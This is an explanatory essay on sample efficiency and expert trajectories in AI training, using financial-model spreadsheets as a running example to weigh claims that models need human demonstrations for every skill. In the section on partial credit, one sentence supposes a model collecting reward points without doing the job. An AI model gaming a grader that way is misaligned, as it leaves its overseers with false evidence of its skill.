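# Do AI Systems Need Human Expert Examples for Every Skill? Sample Efficiency and the Pace of AI Progress

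## What are sample efficiency and expert trajectories?

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who can play a card game after watching ten hands is more sample-efficient than a program that needs ten thousand. An expert trajectory, also called a demonstration, is a step-by-step record of a skilled person doing a task. AI companies can use these records as training examples.

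Both ideas bear on a dispute over how fast AI will spread through the economy. AI models learn from far more data than people do, and AI companies pay experts in many fields to produce still more. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that models need large amounts of expert data for every skill. Some forecasters conclude that AI will enter occupations one at a time, as fast as people can collect the examples, and that AI research itself may be slow to automate. Others answer that models can learn by trial and error, or carry skill over from one field to another. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that AI systems may become good enough at AI research to discover a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.

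### One office skill, stage by stage

Junior bankers spend much of their time building financial models, which are spreadsheets whose formulas turn past results and assumptions into forecasts. The formulas multiply revenue by an assumed cost rate to get operating costs, use those costs to calculate profit, use profit to calculate cash flow, and sometimes estimate what a company is worth. AI systems already do a good part of this work. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), where each task would take an expert at least five hours, the best AI model scored 76.7% in October 2026. AI systems do worse on longer tasks. In *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026), where tasks take a professional 27 hours on average, the best system met 57.6% of the grading criteria that experts had written.

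A model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) across a very large body of text and other data. It picks up what depreciation is and how a lookup function works from accounting textbooks, company filings, computer code and forum threads about broken formulas, even if nobody collected them to teach spreadsheet work. Such text has gaps, however. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that public spreadsheet forums contain little of the specialised knowledge of fields such as finance.

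The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples. For our skill, the ideal example is a trajectory: opening the source files, finding three years of revenue, laying out an assumptions tab, writing the first formulas, noticing that the balance sheet does not balance, and fixing it. Labs fine-tune on successful attempts by models as well as by people, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the training-data business and at AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. *Mint-Agent* (2026) describes a finance model that trained on worked solutions that had passed three rounds of filtering, one of which favoured complete derivations over unsupported jumps.

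Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a task, a software setting in which to attempt it (an RL environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program) and a grader, but no worked examples. The grader is a test, program or judging model that scores each attempt, and people usually call it a verifier when the check is objective. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is the pass rate.

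A common training method compares each rollout's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model makes eight rollouts on one task, and two succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Below that, someone has to show the model how to do the task or train it on easier tasks until it can sometimes solve the hard ones.

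Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this stage to financial modelling in *FinEvo*. They took 11 existing financial models and had an open-weight AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, turn each into ten tasks. Qwen either deleted formulas for a solver to rebuild or planted errors for a solver to find. A fixed program then compared each finished workbook with a reference answer that the solver never saw, and gave a reward of 1 only if every target cell matched. Qwen practised on 88 of the tasks over eight rounds of 256 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts in all. Its success rate rose from 22.7% to 29.1% on the 22 tasks held back for testing, and from 13.1% to 19.2% on 297 tasks from an outside benchmark.

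Those gains are modest, and Qwen's earlier training may well have included some expert trajectories. But this stage of training used no demonstrations from bankers.

The last kind of learning, in-context learning, happens after training. The model learns from material in the current session without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a bank might upload its template, last year's workbook and the files for a deal, then tell the model that percentages should be in italics. The model adapts, but it starts afresh in the next session unless someone supplies the material again. How much it can learn this way depends on how much material it can access during the session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced an experimental setting for the company's coding tool in which the GPT-6 Astra model keeps notes as its context window fills and can search the parts that no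 longer fit.

### What the experts hand over

People enter this process in four ways, and the debate often runs them together.

| Human contribution | In the spreadsheet example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | An accounting textbook, or a forum thread about a formula | Pretraining |
| Expert trajectory | A record of a banker building the workbook, step by step | Supervised fine-tuning |
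| Task with a grader | A request, the source files and a rule for scoring the result | Reinforcement learning, testing |
| Judgment of model output | A banker's verdict that a model's workbook is unfit to send | Improving graders, testing, further training |

Writing a task and a grading rule is different from supplying a trajectory. The rule determines whether a workbook is right, but the model has to work out the steps itself. An hour of expert time also yields more training this way, because a model can attempt the same task hundreds of times, whereas a recorded demonstration shows one way to do it.

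Finished work is easy to confuse with a demonstration of how an expert did it. For Vals AI's test, financial experts wrote the tasks, the grading rubrics and a gold-standard workbook for each task. A company could train a model to imitate these workbooks, but they show only the expert's final result. They leave out the order of work, the false starts and the checks.

Real projects mix these kinds of expert work. BankerToolBench, a test from the data company Handshake AI and McGill University, drew on about 500 current and former investment bankers. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, 172 of them spent more than 5,700 hours designing the tasks. Bankers also judged the AI models' outputs and found none fit to send to a client without changes. The best of those models was GPT-5.4, now several generations old. All of the bankers' labour went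 into tasks, rubrics and verdicts.

OpenAI's Project Mercury is harder to classify. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former bankers were writing prompts and each building about one financial model a week, which they corrected after a review. Forethought counts this work as training demonstrations. It may be, but the finished models could equally serve as reference answers for a grader, and El Chmouri does not report whether OpenAI recorded the steps the bankers took to build them. Patel's evidence has the same problem, because the experts he counts behind each skill in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay include people who write rubrics, which are not trajectories.

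Ordinary text can also be turned into training tasks later. Chi and colleagues collected 18,855 threads from a forum where people helped one another with spreadsheets. They had coding agents work out a correct final workbook from each discussion, which left 5,928 usable tasks. The team skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations, because step-by-step records would have cost even more than tasks, and went straight to reinforcement learning. Better tools raised their small model's score on a standard spreadsheet test from 12.0% to 19.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 23.4%.

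### Three meanings of sample efficiency

A model can look very poor under one meaning of "sample efficiency" and superhuman under another, so it matters which meaning an argument relies on.

Measuring sample efficiency from scratch means starting with a network of random numbers and counting everything the model reads before it becomes competent. People normally mean this when they compare a model's training with a child's upbringing.

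When a model learns one more skill after pretraining, its sample efficiency for that skill depends only on the additional data it needs. Patel complains in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models need too much even then, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up another programming language. The measure also depends on what one counts as a sample. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the count could be 11 workbooks, 88 tasks or 2,048 rollouts. A gain of six percentage points would be very slow progress for a trainee who needed 2,048 attempts, but would look better if the trainee had only 11 old workbooks and no teacher. Forethought counts only the real-world data a system needs to learn a job, so practice material that a model makes for itself (synthetic data) improves the score. That seems the right count if the worry is a shortage of experts. If the worry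 is the computing bill, the right measure is compute efficiency, or how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of skill.

Sample efficiency within a session is how much experience a model needs to learn a task while working on it. The best measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, where the player must discover both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public set the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human who finished the level, and that it needed about half as many on average. Results depend on the software around the model. Astra's best score was 99.9% with a setup that preserves its reasoning between turns, and 62.7% with a plainer one that keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The games are also small and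 deterministic, unlike complex work such as a merger.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains why optimists think only this last meaning matters. They argue that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so wasteful training is tolerable if it produces a model that learns quickly on the job.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

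Saying that a model "lacks data" for a skill leaves open what is missing. Forethought separates three shortages:

- Quantity means more of what the company already has, such as more Wikipedia text or more coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
- Quality means data on the same skills done better, such as expert-curated solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Simply filtering out the bad examples also raises it.
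- Coverage means knowledge or skills that the existing data does not show at all. Forethought's example happens to be ours: expert trajectories for building a financial model in Excel, where the earlier data held only finished models.

The remedies differ, because a thousand more finished workbooks would add quantity without closing the coverage gap. Sonwalkar found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs, or find evidence that should change the decision but don't act on it. More finished workbooks would probably not fix this, since they rarely record why the builder trusted one source over another.

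A coverage gap also doesn't always require a recording of an expert. Pan and colleagues started with only finished models, and the AI worked out the missing steps by trying things until the numbers matched. This works when the AI sometimes succeeds and a grader can detect when it does.

### A strong claim and two weaker ones

The strong claim is that a model needs large volumes of expert trajectories in every skill it is to perform, or, as Patel puts it, "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field and skill". Forethought considers a version that requires millions of trajectories for every job, and argues that this will not hold AI back for long. It grants that today's algorithms need a great deal of data, so its argument depends on better ones being developed. Someone can also accept the strong claim about present training and still expect fast progress. Patel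 (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models lack basic learning abilities, but expects superintelligence by 2030.

A weaker claim is that every skill needs some human input, which could be any of the four kinds. Eleven old workbooks would be enough, or a rubric that took an expert an afternoon to write. On this view, experts remain necessary for every skill, but each new skill could require little from them.

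A still weaker claim is that human input is necessary only where trial and error fails. Trial and error can fail because the model's pass rate is zero, because no grader can tell good work from bad, or because attempts are too slow or expensive to repeat thousands of times. On this view, the number of experts needed depends on how many skills have one of these problems, which is an empirical question about jobs as much as about AI.

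Evidence against one of these claims can leave the others untouched. If a model acquires a skill through reinforcement learning on tasks written by people, without demonstrations of that skill at any stage, the strong claim is wrong about that skill, but the claim about some human input could still be true. If a skill improves without any human material from its field, that is evidence against both claims. The weakest claim would be wrong about a skill that has a sound grader, attempts that take few resources and a workable pass rate, but where progress stalls until experts contribute.

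## Why might a model need human examples in every field?

Patel's argument begins with a limit on reinforcement learning. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes RL as a way of manufacturing data: a company spends a great deal of computing power on attempts, a verifier finds the good ones, and the model trains on those. If there are no good ones, there is nothing to train on. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

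1. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does some of the time.
2. On an unfamiliar skill, a model almost never succeeds.
3. Examples from human experts raise its chance of success enough for RL to get going.
4. The gain does not spread far beyond the skill that the experts demonstrated.
5. So every field, and every skill within it, needs its own supply of expert examples.

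Patel argues most of this only briefly, and his evidence mainly concerns the claim that gains in one skill do not spread to others. Data companies advertise for Word specialists who turn old documents into polished files, lawyers who write realistic due-diligence reports on mergers, and consultants who draft template market research. If skill at one of these tasks carried over to the rest, buying examples of each would waste money. But the job listings only show that companies find the data worth its price. The model might have been able to learn the same skills without the data, only more slowly.

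### From expert systems to pre-baked skills

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had reached much the same conclusion six months earlier from the labs' own practices. Labs were training models ahead of time in skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which Patel called "pre-baking", and a supply chain of companies had grown up to build the training environments. Patel argued that this preparation would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they weren't, human-level AI was not close.

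Patel's best example comes from a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next lab prepares its slides differently, the biologist will need something else tomorrow, and nobody is going to build a training pipeline for each of these. The obstacle here is the effort of building each pipeline, which could be too much for a single lab's slides even if no expert examples were needed.

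The December essay also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) called buying expert questions, answers and reasoning "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems were programs, popular in the 1980s, that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as rules. A program could do well on problems its rules covered but be useless on problems just outside them, and engineers had to repeat the interviews for each new field. Millidge thought that covering all human skill with purchased expert data would be inordinately expensive, take a very long time, and be unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

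The comparison is only partly fair. A neural network stores all its skills in one set of weights, so practice at one can in principle help another, whereas rules for diagnosing blood infections were no use to a program that configured computers. Millidge also says, in a remark Patel does not quote, that RL started to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough, before any RL, to earn some reward. So for many skills, the near-zero success rate that the argument relies on no longer applied by August 2025.

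### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

The claim that RL needs some success to work with comes down to arithmetic. The usual algorithm, which compares each rollout with its group's average, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto choice for training against a verifier. Some older methods need a second model that predicts how well an attempt ought to go, and GRPO does without it. In the version that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out, each rollout gets a number called its advantage:

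advantage = (rollout's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ (group's standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If two rollouts in eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If one in 64 succeeds, the success has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure about −0.13. If none succeeds, every advantage is still zero, so training doesn't even discourage the approach that failed. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) threw out groups in which every rollout failed or every rollout passed, and drew new ones.

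If a group has n independent rollouts, each with pass rate p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 64 rollouts and a pass rate of 2%, that is about 73%.

The pass rate depends on how many steps a model must get right in a row. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts.

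| Steps in the task | Success at each step | Pass rate (p) | Chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 10 | 70% | 2.8% | 84% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.5% | 28% |
| 50 | 95% | 7.7% | 99% |

At 70% per step, the pass rate falls within the 2 to 3% that people in the industry told Barber and Denain is the minimum they want. At 50% per step, 94 groups in 100 are wasted. A modest improvement at each step therefore turns a task on which RL mostly wastes compute into one it can teach, so it makes sense that a lab would pay experts to provide that improvement. The minimum is a matter of cost, though, since a lab willing to run about 3,000 rollouts of the task with a 0.1% pass rate would have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

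These calculations underestimate how often models that check their work will succeed. An agent that notices the balance sheet doesn't balance, and goes back to find out why, will finish long tasks more often than multiplying the success rates of the steps suggests. The calculations can also be too optimistic, because an average pass rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Qwen solved 22.7% of the test workbooks before training. If a model with that score solved every task about a quarter of the time, nearly every large group of attempts would be useful. If it always solved the same quarter of the tasks and never solved the others, no group would be useful.

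Waiting for a lucky success is also risky. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that with groups of eight attempts and a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success. Meanwhile, updates from easier tasks keep changing the same weights and make the model's output less varied. A correct solution that the model used to find once in a hundred attempts can disappear before RL can reinforce it.

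### What is one reward worth?

Even when some attempts succeed, RL gives a model very little information for the amount of text it has to generate. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token during most of pretraining gives the model about 3 bits of information to learn from, where one bit is what you learn from a fair coin flip. An RL rollout with a pass-or-fail grader gives at most one bit, however long it is. Models of the time generated more than 10,000 tokens to solve a competition mathematics problem, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that each rollout uses a million tokens, which would give less than one bit per million tokens.

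A rollout yields a full bit of information only when the pass rate is 50%, where the result is hardest to predict. The average falls to about 0.14 bits at a pass rate of 2%, and to about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A model therefore learns the least per attempt on the skills it knows least about.

Ord suspects that RL produces narrower abilities than pretraining. Pretraining taught models about Ming dynasty politics and fashion advice without their developers aiming for either, whereas RL makes a model very good at what it practises and perhaps little else. If so, that would support Patel's claim that gains do not spread to other skills, but Ord offers this as a hypothesis.

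Ord gives part of a good reply, which is that knowing whether you succeeded at a task is nearly always useful for that task, while the exact wording of someone's hasty forum comment is not. Millidge, who at first agreed with Ord, takes this reply much further in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to nearly perfect in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten, whereas pretraining achieves nothing in ten steps. A lab can also fine-tune a model on its own successful rollouts, with a signal on every token as in pretraining. If bits per token were what mattered, this should easily beat RL, but Millidge reports that it does worse. On this account, RL can learn from a single bit because that bit is all about the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text are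 noise for any one task.

This explains how RL can be so quick once it has started, but not how it gets started. Millidge agrees with Patel that the model must first reach a reasonable pass rate, and thinks RL can change a model's weights only slightly. Labs get models to that point with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model still predicts the next token, but on data closer to the work that RL will target. Millidge describes the industry's plan as covering the valuable tasks more or less directly with human data, showing models enough human exploration that they learn how to explore, or both.

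### Who has to supply the first success?

Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that people must supply examples in every field. RL needs a pass rate above zero, and the calculation is the same however the model reached that rate. Expert demonstrations are one way to get there, and researchers have tried several others.

The simplest alternative to human examples is to start with easier tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. Without using demonstrations, they tried four RL methods, including some designed for scarce rewards, and the model never succeeded with any of them. When they added an equal number of smaller networks to the training data, with five branches of five nodes each, the model learned to solve the large ones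 with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller networks reached about 65% on the large ones.

The choice of easier task mattered a lot. When the extra networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. Neither strategy helped on the large networks. An easy version of a task has to keep what makes the hard version hard, and finding one takes some judgment.

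Tang and colleagues used the same approach on a less artificial problem, operating robot arms in simulation without any demonstrations. Their model began with a success rate of about 2% on three sets of tasks and 0.4% on a fourth set of longer ones. They trained it on the three easier sets first, and its success on the longer tasks rose to 39% before it had practised any of them. They then added the longer tasks to the training. People who build RL environments plan for this kind of improvement. One told Barber and Denain that you might want a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training, and that you might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The learner may even be able to make its own easier problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes a learner that cuts a long problem into short stretches,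 trains on those and then combines what it has learned.

Partial credit is another option, but whether it works depends on how it is scored. Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh score each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. If no attempt ever succeeds, that chance is zero before and after every step, so every score is zero. A grader that can check the intermediate results directly avoids this problem. Pan and colleagues gave a reward only if every target cell in the workbook matched. A reward for each correct cell would distinguish an attempt that got 40 cells right from one that got 10, even if neither finished. Somebody has to write the scoring rule and make sure the model can't collect points without doing the job, but they don't have to supply an example trajectory.

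Hints can also help. One of the earlier methods that Cai and colleagues review starts the model from a late point in a solution, so that it only has to work out the end. In the ten-step task with a 50% chance of success per step, doing the first seven steps for the model raises its pass rate to 12.5%, and its chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts from 6% to more than 99.9%. Once the model can finish from there, training can move the starting point back. Finished work can be used in this way, as when Qwen deleted formulas from existing workbooks and had a solver rebuild them.

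Another AI model can also write the examples. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 mathematics problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions, and then ran RL. On average, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. Twenty examples per round is far from an enormous amount of data. However, the method needs a teacher that already has the skill, so it is more useful to a company that is catching up than to the leader.

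The last alternative is to wait for a stronger base model. If general improvement raised the success rate on each step of our ten-step task from 50% to 70%, the task would become trainable, even if nobody had collected any data for it. Patel would say that base models improve largely because their data improves, and that experts wrote some of that data. In a debate with him on the podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that better pretraining data comes mostly from research into choosing and filtering text. Similarly, he thinks RL environments have improved because researchers know better what to build and because AI systems now do much of the building. Patel also counts the expert judgment that goes into an environment as expert data, but that supports only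 the weaker claim that every skill needs some human input.

### Can RL take a model beyond its base?

Several of these alternatives assume that RL can give a model abilities it didn't already have, but in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether it does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the team read the base model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had solved,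 they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and leaves some others out of reach. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning. This seems to support Patel, because if RL only improves the abilities a model already has, new ones have to come from examples.

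Work on a method called ProRL challenged this finding the same year. By Cai and colleagues' summary, it showed that longer, carefully controlled RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, then showed how both findings could be right. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems in that range made the first attempt more reliable but did not increase what the model could solve in 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, improved its results there and also on problems with 15 to 20, where it had almost always failed. RL on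 problems that were far too hard did not produce these gains.

The same team measured how much pretraining data from a new setting a model needs before RL can help it there. The new setting used the same arithmetic in a different story, such as a school instead of a zoo. Half of the RL practice took place in the new setting. The practice did not work when the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1% it worked, even on problems with 20 operations, although the model had seen only two-operation problems in that setting during pretraining.

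This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about experts. It supports Patel's side because the models needed separate exposure even when only the story changed, and 1% of a 10-billion-token pretraining set is still about 100 million tokens. But that exposure consisted of the simplest problems, with no worked examples of the hard ones, which supports the other side. In the spreadsheet case, the equivalent would be textbook exercises on depreciation, which are already plentiful, with no recordings of bankers. The models had only 100 million parameters, so the result doesn't establish 1% as a threshold for large ones.

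Whether RL adds new skills or strengthens latent ones also matters less than it first seems when deciding if experts are needed. A model that builds a correct workbook once in 200 attempts is no use to a bank, because somebody would have to find the right one among the 200. If RL raises the success rate to nine in ten, the bank can buy a skill it could not buy before, whether or not the base model already had it in latent form. The need for experts depends on whether the model can reach the initial one success in 200 through ordinary text, easier practice or another model, and for many tasks it can.

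The alternatives to human examples look weakest for the work Patel raised with Greenblatt, such as making a company far more profitable or persuading Congress to pass a bill. It is hard to think of easier versions of these tasks that would teach the skills the real ones require, and a model can't attempt to pass the same bill 64 times. Greenblatt answers that models will practise learning quickly in a wide range of other environments, then learn such jobs while doing them. Expert examples would also be hard to get, because few people have steered a major bill through Congress and they did not keep a step-by-step record of how they did it.

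## How much more data do models need than people?

Patel's argument about experts depends on a broader claim that AI models learn from far more data than people do. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference Patel calls close to a million-fold.

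Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens for a person holds up. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered 210 million words by the age of 18, or about 280 million tokens. The ratio of "close to a million" is a bit high, since it fits only the largest training sets. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as large as Patel's 200 million, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times as large. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) put the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

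The number of words people take in also varies a lot. In the code for a 2024 version of Frank's chart, the lower bound is 100,000 words a month, and the upper bound is a million words a month plus, after age five, another 250,000 a week, presumably for reading. By age 20, the total is between 24 million and 435 million words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model that trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 75,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

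None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, though, because models and people end up with different skills. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer some questions about almost every profession. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, seems better than people at predicting the next token, which is the only thing pretraining directly rewards. People may be the worse learners on that task, but they get much further in reasoning with 200 million tokens than a model would. So there is no single number for how much more data models need, and the ratio of tokens consumed is at best a rough guide.

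Children might also get better data than models do, since adults talk to them slowly, repeat themselves and point at things. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* by training language models on the kind of speech children hear. That speech was not uniquely valuable as training data, and they concluded that children learn more efficiently from their data than the models do.

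### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A common objection to counting a person's data only from birth is that evolution spent billions of years preparing the brain. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that much training. Patel puts its size at about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

Patel is being generous to the other side, because evolution can't have handed people a trained network. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into 750 megabytes. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters (the individual weights), which at one byte each would need more than 6,000 times as much space.

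Evolution could have given people a small amount of very useful information. Patel thinks it found good hyperparameters, which are settings such as how strongly the learner reacts to each new example, and good loss functions, which define the errors that learning tries to reduce. Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions mattered more. For example, an urge to investigate whatever is surprising might take very little code to specify but prevent a great deal of aimless exploration.

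But this only explains why people need so little data. It doesn't reduce the amount models need unless researchers can find the same short recipe or a substitute for it.

### Counting what children see

Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, which the token count leaves out. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a child takes in more than a petabyte of visual data by the age of four. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. The text in a training set of 10 trillion tokens takes up about 20 terabytes, so by his estimate the four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data.

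Several numbers in this estimate look too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest an average of about 10 bits a second for each fibre, rather than 10 bytes. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second eye might add only 20% to the information from the first. With these corrections, a child receives about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over some 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12. A modern training set of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bits of real information per token, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the child still receives about 15 times as much.

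Patel, by contrast, estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood with all the senses included, far less than a frontier model gets. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because they treat repetition differently. Gwern calls the raw bit rate meaningless, since someone looking at a computer screen sees nearly the same thing from one second to the next, and notes that an image can usually be reduced to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child takes in one image's worth of new information every second, at 250 tokens per image, the total over 200 million seconds is 50 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. Most seconds probably contain less new information than that.

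The better evidence comes from people who lack a sense. Vision probably supplies about 99% of the data that reaches the brain, so a person born blind grows up with perhaps a hundredth of the usual sensory data. If people learned efficiently because they take in so much sensory data, blindness would severely impair general intelligence, and it doesn't. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That is doubtful for a child whose family signs, because signed conversation is language too. Gwern makes the more careful claim that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

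If pictures and sound explained why people need less text than models, a model trained on them should need much less text too. But as of 2024, Gwern saw no major change in how quickly such models improve with more data. Training on robot data had not helped with other tasks either.

Unlike a model in pretraining, a child can choose what to look at next. In theory, a learner who always picks the most informative example could need exponentially less data, enough to explain the whole gap. Gwern doubts that children choose this way, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. Gwern's mother recalls that a young Gwern spent weeks running Mario into the first pit of a video game to hear the death sound.

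### A video game without the clues

Adults learning something new already know a lot that is relevant to it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple browser game in which players must climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, fetch a key and reach a door. They told players nothing about the goal. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of clue or another, keeping the layout, rules and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new people for each version.

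| What the team changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures hid which surfaces would hold the player | 4.7 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders also stopped looking alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these clues disappeared together | 20 minutes |

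In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the team had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Some who finished said they did so only by memorising the route.

This is good evidence that much of people's apparent speed at learning comes from knowledge they already have, but that knowledge explains only part of the gap. On a smaller game in the experiment, people needed about 3,000 inputs to finish, or 6,500 once the team had disguised it. An RL agent that started from scratch needed about 4 million for either version. Disguising the game cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even if the full elevenfold slowdown from the larger game applied here, the agent would still need more than 100 times as many inputs as people.

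The true effect of prior knowledge is probably larger than elevenfold, because nobody could remove all of it. Players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves you left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled badly, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent also dates from 2018, and RL methods have since become much more sample-efficient. It solved the small game only because it received a bonus for reaching surprising situations. A standard method without the bonus did not come close to solving the game in 10 million steps, which fits Marblestone's view that a good loss function helps a lot.

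Gwern collects other comparisons that try to be fair to neural networks, and thinks the networks do about as well as people or animals in them. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of an artificial network. Another compares the practice games of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, with all the games that professionals have ever played. Using one player's career would be unfair, because players learn openings that earlier generations worked out over many thousands of games.

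### Would a bigger model need less data?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each is worth one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large as Patel's guess for a frontier model. Larger models learn more from each token, so models may be inefficient mainly because they are small. Patel answers that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as current models, a claim based on a short calculation from a formula.

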